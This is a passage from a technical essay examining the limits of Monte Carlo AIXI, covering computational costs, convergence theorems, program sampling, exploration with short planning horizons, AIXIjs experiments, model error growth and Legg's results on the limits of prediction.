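node updates, compared with 2,304 in Pacman. If the memory has to cover a fixed number of cycles, both D and the number of percept bits grow with the size of the percept. The cost per cycle therefore grows with its square, and an image with twice as many pixels takes four times as much work.

The search times for Extended Tiger imply a speed of about 8 million node updates per second on the original workstation. At that speed, simulating one cycle with image observations would take more than six minutes. With a horizon of four cycles and 500 simulations, as in Pacman, the agent would take almost nine days to choose an action.

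FAC-CTW uses deeper trees for the later bits of a percept, which would add 50% to the number of updates for the image and bring the total to 4.8 billion per imagined cycle. Shortening the memory to D = 96 would still leave about 1.6 billion updates per cycle, because each bit's tree also uses all the earlier bits of the same image. The tree for the last bit would be more than 56,000 levels deep.

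Memory would be a problem from the first frame. Almost every long context in an image is new, so each real frame could add about 3.2 billion nodes. Even at 8 bytes per node, that is about 26 gigabytes, more than the workstation's 24. A program could store contexts that have occurred only once in a more compact form, but it would still have to learn from them.

The order of the bits makes this learning especially slow. If the agent reads the image row by row, the pixel to the left of the current one comes just before it, but the pixel directly above is 84 places back. To use that pixel, a tree must first branch on the 664 bits in between.

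Suppose camera noise randomly changes one bit in each pixel. A tree that looks back 40 pixels, less than half a row, must divide its data among 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) contexts, even if the scene never changes. Two images that look identical to a person will almost never lead to the same leaf, so the agent can't use what it learned from one to predict what follows the other.

Sound raises the same difficulties. A single channel of CD-quality audio has 44,100 samples per second, each with 16 bits. A context of 96 bits holds six samples, or about a seventh of a millisecond, and a spoken word lasts thousands of times longer. One vibration of the A above middle C lasts about 100 samples, so the agent would need a context of about 1,600 bits to detect that the waveform repeats.

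Veness and colleagues point out that future versions could predict larger units, such as whole numbers or pixels, instead of single bits. This would reduce the number of predictions per image, but an agent would still need a way to recognize that different images show similar things.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem that limits FAC-CTW's prediction error to logarithmic growth applies only to environments with a fixed rule and a bounded memory. Even in those environments, it guarantees little until the agent has run for more cycles than the tree has leaves.

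Strictly speaking, the agent's model class contains none of these environments, because their probabilities are fixed while KT estimates keep changing as data arrives. The theorem still holds because the estimates approach the fixed probabilities fast enough.

Many environments fall outside the theorem because an agent would need unlimited memory to predict them perfectly. In Tiger, for example, the tiger stays where it is while the agent keeps listening, so every report since a door last opened is evidence of its position. If the last eight reports are evenly split, the one before them can still determine which position is more likely. Older reports can matter in this way however many the agent remembers, so no finite context is always enough.

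The agent still played almost perfectly in Tiger, so the theorem's conditions are not necessary for good performance. Two reports that agree make the tiger's position about 97% certain, and a good player opens a door soon afterwards, so it rarely needs anything older than the eight or nine cycles in its context. In Pacman, by contrast, the positions of walls and pellets remain important for hundreds of cycles.

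The theorem also doesn't cover rules that change. Suppose an opponent in a board game has made the same reply to a certain position 1,000 times and then switches to a different one. The KT estimate gives old and new data the same weight, so a leaf that has recorded 1,000 zeros needs 1,000 ones before its estimate gives both the same probability. The agent may adapt sooner if something in its recent history signals the change, because a longer context can then separate the old data from the new. Without such a signal, its predictions will be wrong for a long time.

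The argument that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible one requires another condition, which Veness and colleagues call ergodicity. An environment is *ergodic* if, under some policy, every possible sequence of n cycles keeps recurring forever. This rules out mistakes that the agent can never undo, such as a robot driving off a cliff. The result on prediction doesn't need this condition, because it holds whatever actions the agent takes.

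The theorem therefore supports the results in small domains better than it supports any extension to complex ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues, who include Hutter and Veness, likewise write that CTW is universal only for sources with bounded memory, not for all computable sources.

### Sampling programs instead

If suffix trees are too limited, an alternative is to keep AIXI's original model class and sample programs from it, as the planner samples futures. This idea predates Monte Carlo AIXI. Veness and colleagues mention a 2008 algorithm by Sergey Pankov that samples programs according to their weight under the universal prior, and a related 2002 method by Jürgen Schmidhuber. They also note that brute-force universal learning is feasible in tiny domains.

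The universal prior describes a sampling process. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains it through Solomonoff's question of how likely a universal Turing machine is to produce a particular output when it runs randomly chosen programs. If coin tosses determine the bits, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−l</sup>, the weight that AIXI gives it. Finding the right program by sampling therefore takes 2<sup>l</sup> attempts on average. This is about a million for l = 20, and for l = 100 it is the same factor that makes AIXItl impractical. Trying all the programs in order would take about as long.

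Several programs may describe the same environment, for example because one contains an unnecessary instruction. This increases the chance of finding a suitable program, but only by a factor that doesn't grow with l.

Sampling works much better for planning than for learning because every sampled future contributes to the average reward. In learning, a program that prints definite percepts counts only if it has reproduced the whole history, and almost all random programs fail to do so. If the simplest explanation of the history takes 100 bits, even a billion billion samples will almost certainly contain no program that fits. The accuracy of an average usually depends on the size of the sample rather than the number of possibilities, but this doesn't help when the programs that fit have a total weight of about 10<sup>−30</sup>.

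### A proposal based on neural networks

Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, tried to make this kind of sampling more efficient. His algorithm samples recurrent neural networks instead of ordinary programs. These networks have memory because they feed part of their output back into themselves, and with suitable weights and enough resources they can perform any computation. They always produce an output, so the algorithm never has to wait for a program that may run forever. Any actual network has a limited size, and Di Franco describes his model class as Turing machines with bounded resources.

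The algorithm first draws a large sample of networks from a prior that approximates AIXI's. A network's complexity is the number of bits needed to describe its weights precisely enough to preserve its behavior, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. Many important networks are very rare under this prior, so the algorithm uses a technique for estimating the probability of rare events. This technique works through a series of thresholds, keeps the samples that pass each one, and generates new samples near them.

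The networks predict the probability of each input bit. After every observation, the algorithm multiplies a network's weight in the mixture by the probability it gave to the bits that arrived. Once a few networks hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies the successful ones with small random changes and drops the rest. Searching over networks this way has an advantage over sampling ordinary programs, because a small change to a network's parameters often has a small effect on its behavior, while a single wrong bit can make a program useless.

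To plan, the algorithm uses the networks to generate possible futures up to a chosen horizon, predicting both the agent's own actions and its percepts. It then groups the futures by their first action and chooses the action with the highest average reward. Because the later actions come from predictions of what the agent would do rather than a search for the best choice, the algorithm has much the same weakness as the one-step rollout planner.

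Di Franco reported no experiments. He mentioned only a prototype program and left the results for a second part, which was still in preparation. The paper therefore describes how one might sample from a much richer model class, but it does not show that an agent can learn anything useful this way.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the method would scale. Di Franco acknowledged that the space of possible networks grows roughly exponentially with the size of the network, as do the resources needed to maintain the sample. He suggested a sample size of 2 to the power of the size of the parameter space. If this means the number of weights, a network with 40 weights would require about a trillion samples. A standard LSTM, the type of network he chose, has 40 weights with only two memory cells and two inputs. He suggested building large networks from small modules to reduce the resources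 needed, but did not test this either.

### What random programs produce

Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a large number of random programs in a seven-instruction variant of BF, the minimal programming language of the AIQ test. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and could print up to 256 symbols. They note that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare or play chess, but is extremely unlikely to. Most outputs were simple repetitions, and only about 1 program in 5,000 produced anything less regular.

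Even short programs are hard to find this way. With seven equally likely instructions, a particular 20-instruction program comes up on average once in 7<sup>20</sup> (about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup>) attempts. A computer testing a million programs per second would take about 2,500 years to make that many attempts.

A better way of choosing programs can help. Grau-Moya and colleagues discarded programs with uninteresting outputs and trained a simple model to imitate the rest. Generating programs with this model, which chose each instruction based on the previous two, raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%, a 137-fold improvement. They also proved that changing the probabilities in this way keeps the prior universal, as long as every program still has some chance of being chosen and a few other mild conditions hold.

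The 137-fold improvement is large, but the work of searching for a program grows exponentially with the program's length. If the same gain applied to the search for one particular program, the agent could find programs about seven bits longer with the same amount of work, since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. To reach much longer ones, it would need a sampler with a good deal of prior information about which programs were likely to be useful.

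Grau-Moya and colleagues used random programs as training data instead of searching for the right program during an agent's life. They trained neural networks to predict the programs' outputs, with 500,000 training steps and 128 sequences per step. They hoped that a trained network would learn general methods of prediction and could apply them to new data without running any programs.

In a separate test with data from random suffix trees up to 24 levels deep, the largest LSTMs and Transformers tested predicted about as well as CTW, which is optimal for such data. This shows that a network can learn to do what CTW does, at least for sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times as long, the LSTMs still did well but the Transformers failed.

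The evidence for more general prediction is weaker. Networks trained on random programs made larger errors when the program behind a sequence was longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and found that this training made the Transformers only slightly more accurate. None of the tests required the networks to choose actions or plan. Grau-Moya and colleagues caution that they cannot guarantee the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method, and that random programs may have little in common with the tasks people care about.

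## What does a short horizon do to exploration, and how do model errors grow over a long one?

Monte Carlo AIXI learns only from the percepts that follow its own actions, so it has to decide when to give up some reward to learn more. In principle, its planner makes this decision along with every other. But Veness and colleagues name this tradeoff as their agent's second main limitation, because the full Bayesian solution is intractable unless the planning horizon is "unrealistically small". An agent with such a short horizon overlooks many good reasons to explore, while an agent with a long horizon depends much more on the accuracy of its learned model.

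### Exploring when the information pays

An ideal agent that knows its lifespan plans over all the cycles it has left. Suppose it stands at the start of a corridor. Walking to the end takes six steps, each with a reward of −1. In the seventh cycle, the agent receives a reward of either 20 or 0 and returns to the start. This final reward is the same on every walk, and standing still gives a reward of 0. One walk therefore totals 14 if the final reward is 20 and −6 if it is 0.

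If the agent has seven cycles left and assigns probability p to the reward being there, the expected value of the walk is 14p − 6(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 30%. With 70 cycles left, the agent can repeat a successful walk ten times and gain 140, while a failed walk still loses only 6, so it should try the corridor if p is above about 4%.

| Planning horizon | Gain if the reward exists | Probability needed to justify the first walk |
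|---|---|---|
| 4 cycles | −4 | the agent never walks |
| 7 cycles | 14 | 30% |
| 70 cycles | 140 | 4.1% |
| 700 cycles | 1,400 | 0.43% |

With a horizon of four cycles, the agent counts only the penalties for the first four steps, so it stays at the start even if it is certain of the later reward. The horizon moves forward by one cycle each time, so the agent makes the same choice in every cycle. Extra simulations don't change that choice, because they only confirm that the four steps carry a total penalty of 4.

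Veness and colleagues argue that the agent's average reward should approach the best possible average, but this argument also depends on a long horizon. The theorem behind it applies to an agent that plans to the end of its life in every cycle, while their actual agent looked at most 12 cycles ahead.

### Random actions as a substitute

Veness and colleagues chose the longest fixed horizon their computing resources allowed and made the agent take random actions with a probability that shrank over time. They reasoned that in many domains a little planning is enough once the agent knows how the environment works.

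We can use the published settings for the exploration probability εγ<sup>t</sup> to calculate how many random actions the agent would have taken, on average, by the time it had enough experience to play near-optimally.

| Domain | ε | γ | Random actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Cheese Maze | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 2,200 | 88% |
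| TicTacToe | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 393,000 | 79% |
| Extended Tiger | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 39,000 | 78% |
| Tiger | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 9,100 | 36% |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 8,300 | 33% |
| 1d-maze | 0.9 | 0.99 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Kuhn Poker | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 9,900 | 0.2% |

In four of the eight domains, more than three quarters of the agent's experience came from random actions. This worked because the domains are small and forgiving.

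In Tiger, choosing at random between listening and the two doors gives an average reward of about −30, so the agent lost roughly 276,000 points over 9,100 random actions. Near-optimal play earns 1.12 points per cycle, so making up the loss would take about 246,000 cycles. The published scores don't include this loss.

Random actions also rarely find distant rewards. Suppose the agent in the corridor has four actions, and any action other than the next step sends it back to the start. If it always acts at random, it completes the six steps on average once in 4,096 attempts. If only 10% of its actions are random and it otherwise stands still, it takes each step with probability 2.5% and completes all six about once in 4 billion attempts.

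Even after finding the reward once, an agent with a horizon of four cycles still needs random actions for the first three steps, because the reward lies beyond its horizon until it has taken them.

An ideal agent would also weigh the danger of an unfamiliar action against what it might learn, but choosing at random accounts for neither. The probability of a random action also falls at the same rate whether the agent has explored everything or has yet to find the most important part of its environment.

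Veness and colleagues acknowledge that harder domains may need a better way to explore. They point to algorithms that explore systematically and come with guarantees, but these are for Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the full state. They leave open whether similar methods exist for Bayesian agents that plan from their whole history.

### Why planning to the end of life may not be enough

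Even unlimited computing power would not guarantee enough exploration. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) restates Laurent Orseau's theorem that in some computable environments, AIXI's expected reward stays below the best possible by a fixed amount forever. At some point, AIXI calculates that exploring further would lower its expected reward, so it stops exploring even though a better policy exists.

AIXI does learn the true value of the policy it follows, but that doesn't tell it what would happen if it did something else.

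A bad prior can have the same effect much sooner. Aslanides built a grid in which the agent started out almost sure that the neighboring squares were traps where it would lose 5 points per cycle forever. It lost only 1 point per cycle by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole run and never discovered that there were no traps. A longer horizon doesn't make this agent more likely to explore, because it also multiplies the expected loss from a trap.

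Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that every policy is Pareto optimal. The property therefore doesn't distinguish a good explorer from a bad one.

The thesis discusses two agents that do better in the long run. BayesExp follows the Bayesian plan most of the time, but switches to a policy of pure information-gathering whenever it expects to learn more than a set threshold. The other agent uses *Thompson sampling*, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 and that works as follows:

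1. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, so more probable environments come up more often.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment for a certain number of cycles, updating its beliefs as usual.
3. It draws a new environment and starts again.

An agent that commits to one guess at a time tests possibilities that a Bayesian planner would judge not worth testing. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike and colleagues, proves two guarantees for such an agent when its model class is countable and contains the true environment. The expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, its regret (the total reward it has lost compared with the best policy) grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per cycle approaches zero.

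The second guarantee needs the extra condition because an agent may fall into a trap while learning. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet the first guarantee, which compares its performance only with what it can still achieve from its present situation.

Thompson sampling still requires planning over a long horizon. It reduces the computation per simulation, because the agent plans in a single environment instead of a mixture and doesn't have to work out how its beliefs might change. But the agent needs the best policy for the environment it has drawn, and the computation required to find one still grows exponentially with the horizon.

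The theory also requires the agent to follow that policy for an *effective horizon*, a period long enough to cover all but a small fraction of the discounted future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, the agent has to look 459 cycles ahead to cover 99% of the total discount weight, and the first six cycles cover only 5.9%.

### The AIXIjs experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares several of these agents using AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. The test environment is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it sees only whether each neighboring tile is a wall. It loses 1 point for walking onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile but gives 100 points with 75% probability in each cycle.

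The agents used the same planner as Monte Carlo AIXI, normally with 600 simulations and a horizon of six cycles. Aslanides and his coauthors averaged the results over 50 runs. In the thesis, each run typically lasted 200 cycles.

The agents used one of two model classes instead of suffix trees. In the first, the agent knew the maze but not the dispenser's location, which left 100 possibilities. In the second, it had separate beliefs about the contents of each tile. Listing every possible maze was infeasible, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has 2<sup>36</sup> (about 70 billion) layouts. Both model classes contain so much knowledge of the maze that the experiments provide little evidence about learning from raw percepts, but they make exploration and planning easier to study.

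Aslanides varied the planning settings for an agent that knew the environment exactly. In the maze, its performance depended little on the horizon. A longer horizon needs exponentially more simulations to be useful, and on many layouts even a Bayesian agent that had to search for the dispenser could manage with a horizon of two. It could use its beliefs to choose one tile at a time, because any unexplored neighbor might give a reward immediately. The agent also lost 1 point per cycle while waiting on an empty tile, so exploring lost no more points than doing nothing.

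A second environment, called the chain, removed this advantage. The agent could collect 4 points in every cycle, or go without reward for most of a six-cycle sequence and then receive 1,000. After five cycles, the small rewards total 20 and waiting has earned nothing, but after six they total 24 and waiting has earned 1,000. Aslanides found that the agent chose the best policy with a horizon of six or more and a worse one with a shorter horizon, as in the corridor example. The agent knew the rules of the chain perfectly, so better learning could not have helped.

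With very few simulations, the informed agent could not find the dispenser. Aslanides considered about 400 simulations a realistic minimum, and expected an agent that still had to learn the dispenser's location to need more. Even the informed agent did worse than the theoretical optimum. The planner treats every history as new, so it wastes simulations on plans such as going left, right, left and right again.

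The **Bayesian agent** is a version of AIXI with one of the two small model classes. Its results varied widely from run to run, depending on how soon it found the dispenser, and it had effectively stopped exploring by about cycle 150. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one without finding the best.

The two publications give opposite results for the model with separate beliefs about each tile. Aslanides reports that the agent earned considerably less reward with this model, while Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent performed significantly better. In both, the agent explored more of the maze with this model because finding one dispenser didn't rule out others.

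Knowledge-seeking agents ignore the reward from the environment and plan to gain information instead. The most successful one received an internal reward for reducing the uncertainty in its beliefs. With separate beliefs about each tile, it explored 98.8% of the reachable maze in 200 cycles. Two others, which sought percepts they considered improbable, reached 86.9% and 72.7%. A tile that produced random noise trapped both of them because every new percept was improbable. The first agent ignored the tile because observing noise did not reduce its uncertainty.

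A short horizon handicaps these agents less because they receive their internal reward as soon as they see something new. An agent that explores to get later reward has to plan far enough ahead to see the benefit.

One result is a reason for caution about these comparisons. With the simpler model class, the two agents that sought improbable percepts earned more reward than the Bayesian agent, even though only the Bayesian agent was trying to earn reward. They benefited from a coincidence, since the dispenser was the only source of randomness and also the only source of reward. But Aslanides had expected the Bayesian agent to do at least as well. Giving it 2,000 simulations made little difference, and he could not rule out a programming error.

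The Thompson sampling agent has a better guarantee than the Bayesian agent but performed worse. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser before cycle 50. When it sampled a tile within six moves as the dispenser's location, it went there and waited until it was time to sample again, although four cycles without a reward are enough to rule out a tile with more than 99% confidence. If the tile was farther away, the reward was beyond the planning horizon and the agent did nothing useful.

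Aslanides knew of no good compromise between a shorter horizon, which would have reduced the waiting, and a longer one, which would have brought more tiles within reach. When both agents had a horizon of ten and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap between them narrowed because Thompson sampling could run more simulations in that time.

It still did much better than a Q-learning agent that took random actions 5% of the time. That agent rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward remained negative after 200 cycles. Random exploration was probably not the only cause of its poor results, since it also couldn't tell apart tiles with the same surrounding walls.

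### How model errors grow with the horizon

A longer horizon would let the agent see more distant rewards, but it would also make the agent rely on predictions about a more distant future. Veness and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error for environments that suffix trees can describe. They compared the expected reward of a policy over the next m cycles according to the learned model with its true expected reward. Over n cycles of experience, the squared differences satisfy

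$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E\Big[\big(v_t^{\text{model}}-v_t^{\text{true}}\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;2\,m^3\,r_{\max}^2\,B_n$$

where r<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward. B<sub>n</sub> depends on how hard the environment is to learn: it is the code length of the correct suffix trees plus the learning cost from the bound on prediction error, which grows logarithmically with n.

The formula contains three factors of the horizon m. The total reward over m cycles can be as large as m · r<sub>max</sub>, so wrong probabilities can shift the estimate by an amount proportional to m, and squaring this error gives m². The third factor arises because each cycle lies within the horizon of up to m decisions, so an error in predicting it counts up to m times.

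Going from a horizon of 4 to one of 40 therefore multiplies the bound by 1,000. Its square root, which bounds the typical error, grows about 32-fold. The total available reward grows tenfold, so the bound on the typical error grows about 3.2-fold relative to that total.

Suppose each percept has two bits, a tree with eight leaves describes each bit, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each tree takes 15 bits to encode, and after 10,000 cycles B<sub>n</sub> is about 128. With a horizon of 4, the bound on the typical error is about 1.3, out of a possible total reward of 4. With a horizon of 40, the bound is 40.5, which exceeds the possible total of 40 and so guarantees nothing. The bound falls below a tenth of the possible total after about 126,000 cycles with the shorter horizon and 1.5 million with the longer one.

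This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be far smaller. For any fixed horizon, the average error also shrinks with experience, as long as the environment fits the model class.

The agent's own formulas show how errors can build up within a simulation. Because KT estimates never reach 0 or 1, the model sometimes produces a percept bit that could not occur in reality. A leaf that has recorded the same result n times does so with probability 0.5/(n + 1). For percepts of 24 bits, as in Pacman, and an environment where every bit is fully predictable, the chance that a simulation contains no false bit is as follows:

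| Results recorded for each bit | Over 4 cycles | Over 40 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% |

A false bit then becomes part of the context for later predictions. This may create a combination of bits that the agent has rarely or never seen, where its predictions are much less reliable, so one error makes others more likely. In Pacman, the model might generate a ghost where none could be and then predict a chase.

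Many false bits do no harm. An error about a distant wall may not affect any reward, and in some environments old errors soon become irrelevant, as in Tiger, where opening a door starts a new round. The published experiments don't show how much these errors matter, because Veness and colleagues used a single horizon in each domain, and Aslanides varied the horizon only for an agent that knew its environment exactly.

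The agent also partly corrects for model errors, because it performs only the first action of each plan and then replans from a real percept. An error late in a simulation matters only if it changes which first action looks best. But when the only large reward is 40 cycles away, the choice of first action depends on the end of the simulation, where predictions are least reliable.

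## Would faster computers remove the limits?

A faster computer would let Monte Carlo AIXI run more simulations in the same time. But each extra cycle of planning multiplies the work, so even a huge gain in speed adds only a few cycles to the horizon. Extra speed helps the learned model even less, because the model is limited mainly by a lack of experience.

### What extra speed adds to the horizon

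Suppose the agent uses full-width search, which examines all b continuations in every cycle. The work for a horizon of m cycles is then proportional to b<sup>m</sup>. On a computer F times as fast, the agent can reach a longer horizon m′ in the same time, where b<sup>m′</sup> = F · b<sup>m</sup>. Taking logarithms gives

$$m'-m=\frac{\log F}{\log b}$$

A given speed-up adds the same number of cycles to the horizon whether the agent starts from 4 cycles or 40. With b = 8, a million-fold speed-up adds 6.6 cycles. If computers doubled in speed every two years for a century, they would become 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) times as fast, which would add 50/3, or about 17, cycles. The true gains are slightly smaller (about 6 and 16 cycles from a starting horizon of four) because a longer simulation also takes more time.

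| Continuations per cycle (b) | Cycles gained from a million-fold speed-up | Cycles gained from a century of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 145 | 364 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 256 (every code in Kuhn Poker) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2<sup>26</sup> (every code in Pacman) | 0.8 | 1.9 |

More machines don't help much either. With b = 8, ten billion copies of the original workstation, sharing the work perfectly, could search only 11 cycles further ahead.

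A few more cycles can still matter a great deal. In the corridor example, the reward comes in the seventh cycle, so an agent with a horizon of four never walks towards it. Going from four cycles to seven takes 8³ = 512 times the computing power, which would take 18 years if computing power doubles every two years. That rate is far too slow for tasks that need hundreds of cycles. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 needs a horizon of 459 cycles, and getting there from four would take about 2,700 years.

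Selective search does better when it can discard most continuations early. Its gain from a faster computer then depends on the branching factor among plans that look nearly as good as the best one, so the top rows of the table apply. Discarding continuations early requires a few percepts to account for most of the probability and bad actions to show their effects soon. For the opening of Freeway, a three-action Atari game with an effective horizon of at most 10.2, a million-fold speed-up adds 12.6 to the effective horizon the search can handle, which is more than the game's entire effective horizon. But when early rewards point away from the best plan, UCT can need far more simulations than an exhaustive search.

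The agent can also use the extra speed to improve accuracy. At a fixed horizon, the typical sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so a million times as many simulations reduce it by a factor of a thousand. In Tiger, where the agent needed 25,000 simulations to overcome the noise, a faster computer would have solved the problem.

### What speed cannot do for the model

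If computer speed kept doubling for a century, computing time would no longer be an obstacle to learning from images. An agent that took almost nine days to choose an action from 84 × 84 images would take less than a nanosecond, but it still wouldn't be able to interpret the images.

The agent's suffix trees would still need about 4 · 2<sup>k</sup> cycles of experience to learn a rule that depends on k bits and has no simpler structure. If the environment is a simulation that speeds up with the agent, running 2<sup>50</sup> times as many cycles in the same time could let the agent learn a rule over 70 bits (just under nine 8-bit pixels) in the five days that a 20-bit rule takes now, provided that its memory grew by the same factor.

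In the physical world, a faster computer can't speed up the agent's experience. A robot that acted ten times a second for a century would go through about 32 billion cycles. That is enough experience to learn a rule over almost 33 bits, or four pixels, however fast its computer is.

Joel Veness made much the same distinction in an online discussion of the program. Someone who had tested the code reported that it could find only the simplest patterns, and only in small, heavily prepared problems. The tester thought a hundred years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would not enable the agent to tell apart the faces in two JPEG files.

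Veness wrote that a century of Moore's law would significantly improve even the existing program. But he called the difference in generalisation between Solomonoff induction and the agent's mixture of suffix trees massive, and said the mixture would never get anywhere near Solomonoff's full power. With a reasonable amount of data, the mixture can exploit only very simple structure. Where the data has no such structure, the agent does little better than learning by rote. Veness expected future versions to generalise better on certain kinds of data, but only through very incremental progress. He expected the next version to remain restricted to toy domains, though more interesting ones.

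The calculations support both parts of his answer. The JPEG test is harsher than necessary, because compression removes many of the regularities between neighbouring bits that suffix trees could use. Uncompressed pixels would make the task easier, but it would still be very hard, because even then two photographs of the same face share almost no long contexts.

### Did the experiments answer the critics?

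Before Monte Carlo AIXI, even people close to the theory conceded that it had produced little of practical use. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) called the scaled-down methods "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". None of these methods had become mainstream, and the theory had mainly been used to study superintelligent machines mathematically.

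Four years later, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote that the new experiments were "finally muting earlier critique" that the approach was only a theory. For the first time, he wrote, a single agent had adapted to a diverse range of environments without any domain knowledge. He called the results only the beginning and wanted to add long-term memory and better planning heuristics. He also thought a variant of the agent could feasibly learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games solely by trial and error, which he said would be sensational.

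The experiments show that AIXI can lead to a runnable agent. The agent started without the rules of the games, but its designers chose the percept encoding, context depth, horizon and exploration schedule separately for each domain, and these choices build in some knowledge of the problem. It is also unclear how much of the agent's success comes from the theory. As Hutter notes, the agent combines a method from data compression with one from computer Go. AIXI supplied the plan for putting them together, but the domains were too small to show that the plan would work in larger ones.

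Agents did learn to play arcade games, as forecast, but by a different method. DQN, a deep-learning method that uses neither suffix trees nor tree search, later learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen.

Critics in online forums objected more generally that any scheme for approximating AIXI amounts to an exponential search. This is true of AIXItl and of sampling random programs, where the work doubles with every extra bit of program length, but not of context tree weighting, which averages over a doubly exponential number of trees in time proportional to their depth. The learning half of Monte Carlo AIXI uses context tree weighting, and its actual flaw is that it avoids exponential search by giving up most of AIXI's model class. The objection does apply to the planning half, at least in bad cases.

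A defender replied that some problems are so hard that any universal problem solver must take exponential time on them. That is a fair answer about the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues proved something similar for every planner that can only sample from a simulator. But a planner must also be useful outside the worst case. In the critic's examples, freight scheduling and compilers, programmers give up on solving every instance and look for methods that handle the common ones well. The existence of hard problems doesn't justify an agent taking exponential time on easy ones too.

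Others in these discussions thought the theory had achieved something important by reducing general intelligence to sequence prediction. Nobody agrees on how to measure progress towards general intelligence, but a predictor can be scored exactly by the number of bits it needs to encode the data. Hutter had already turned this idea into a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia, arguing that compressing well is closely related to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently.

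Compression is a well-defined target for a predictor, but it isn't quite the right one for an agent. Suppose an agent receives an 84 × 84 8-bit image and a single reward bit in every cycle. A predictor that encodes the image 1% more compactly saves about 560 bits per cycle, while one that learns to predict the reward perfectly instead of guessing it saves one bit. The compression score would rank the first far higher, although the second may be much more useful to the agent.

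A better predictor also has to be fast, because the planner uses it in every simulated cycle. With b = 8, replacing suffix trees with a model that takes 1,000 times as long per percept would shorten the horizon by 3.3 cycles on the same computer. The better predictions could be well worth the shorter horizon, but more computing time for prediction leaves less for planning.

One programmer who had written a version of the agent doubted that even a planet's worth of computing power would make it superhuman. The first reason was that suffix trees prioritize the most recent bits, so they make only weak connections across a stretch of noise. The second was that the tree search tries every action at least once, which is wasteful when there are many. With 1,000 possible actions, 500 simulations can't try them all. The programmer considered both problems merely technical and suggested grouping actions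 into larger units.

The reply was that nearly all of the difficulty lies in the first of these "technical" problems. Most of machine learning consists of choosing predictors that work and then acting on them, and the hard part is finding good hypotheses about an environment much more complex than the agent. The experiments support this reply. The agent already weights its hypotheses exactly, but it fails on images because none of those hypotheses is good.

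### Can a short program be a powerful predictor?

Veness had joined a discussion that began with a question about program length. AIXI's definition fits on one line, so perhaps a short program could be highly intelligent with enough computing power. One participant reported that Monte Carlo AIXI compiles to about three megabytes, most of it mathematical libraries, and another thought AIXItl would fit on a page.

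Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that prediction has a limit even with unlimited time, memory and data. He considered programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

For any such predictor, the proof builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. The predictor is therefore wrong every time. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program for it needs only the predictor and a short routine that reverses its guesses. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the routine takes 100, then the predictor is wrong about every bit of some sequence with complexity 10,100 or less.

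A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have complexity of at least n minus a constant. Predicting at random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor considers less likely. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning.

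Legg also proved that a complexity only slightly above n is sufficient. The predictor must contain the number of programs of up to n bits that run forever and keep producing output. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then follows the first one that agrees with the data. The number takes about n bits to write down, and no general procedure can find it, so most of the predictor's length is information it could not have computed.

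AIXI avoids the theorem only because it is incomputable, so the brevity of its equation doesn't carry over to any program that runs. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) conclude that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data. Faster computers would not remove this limit, because the theorem already allows unlimited computation. Approximations that improve with more computing time don't avoid it either. As Sterkenburg points out, an agent that has to make a prediction must stop calculating at some point. If it stops by a computable rule, it is an ordinary computable predictor and will fail on some computable sequence.

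This limits short general algorithms less than it seems. A simple predictor can't learn every complex sequence, but it can learn some that are far more complex than itself. For example, if a sequence repeats the same million random bits forever, its shortest program is about a million bits long, but a short program that looks for repetitions will learn it.

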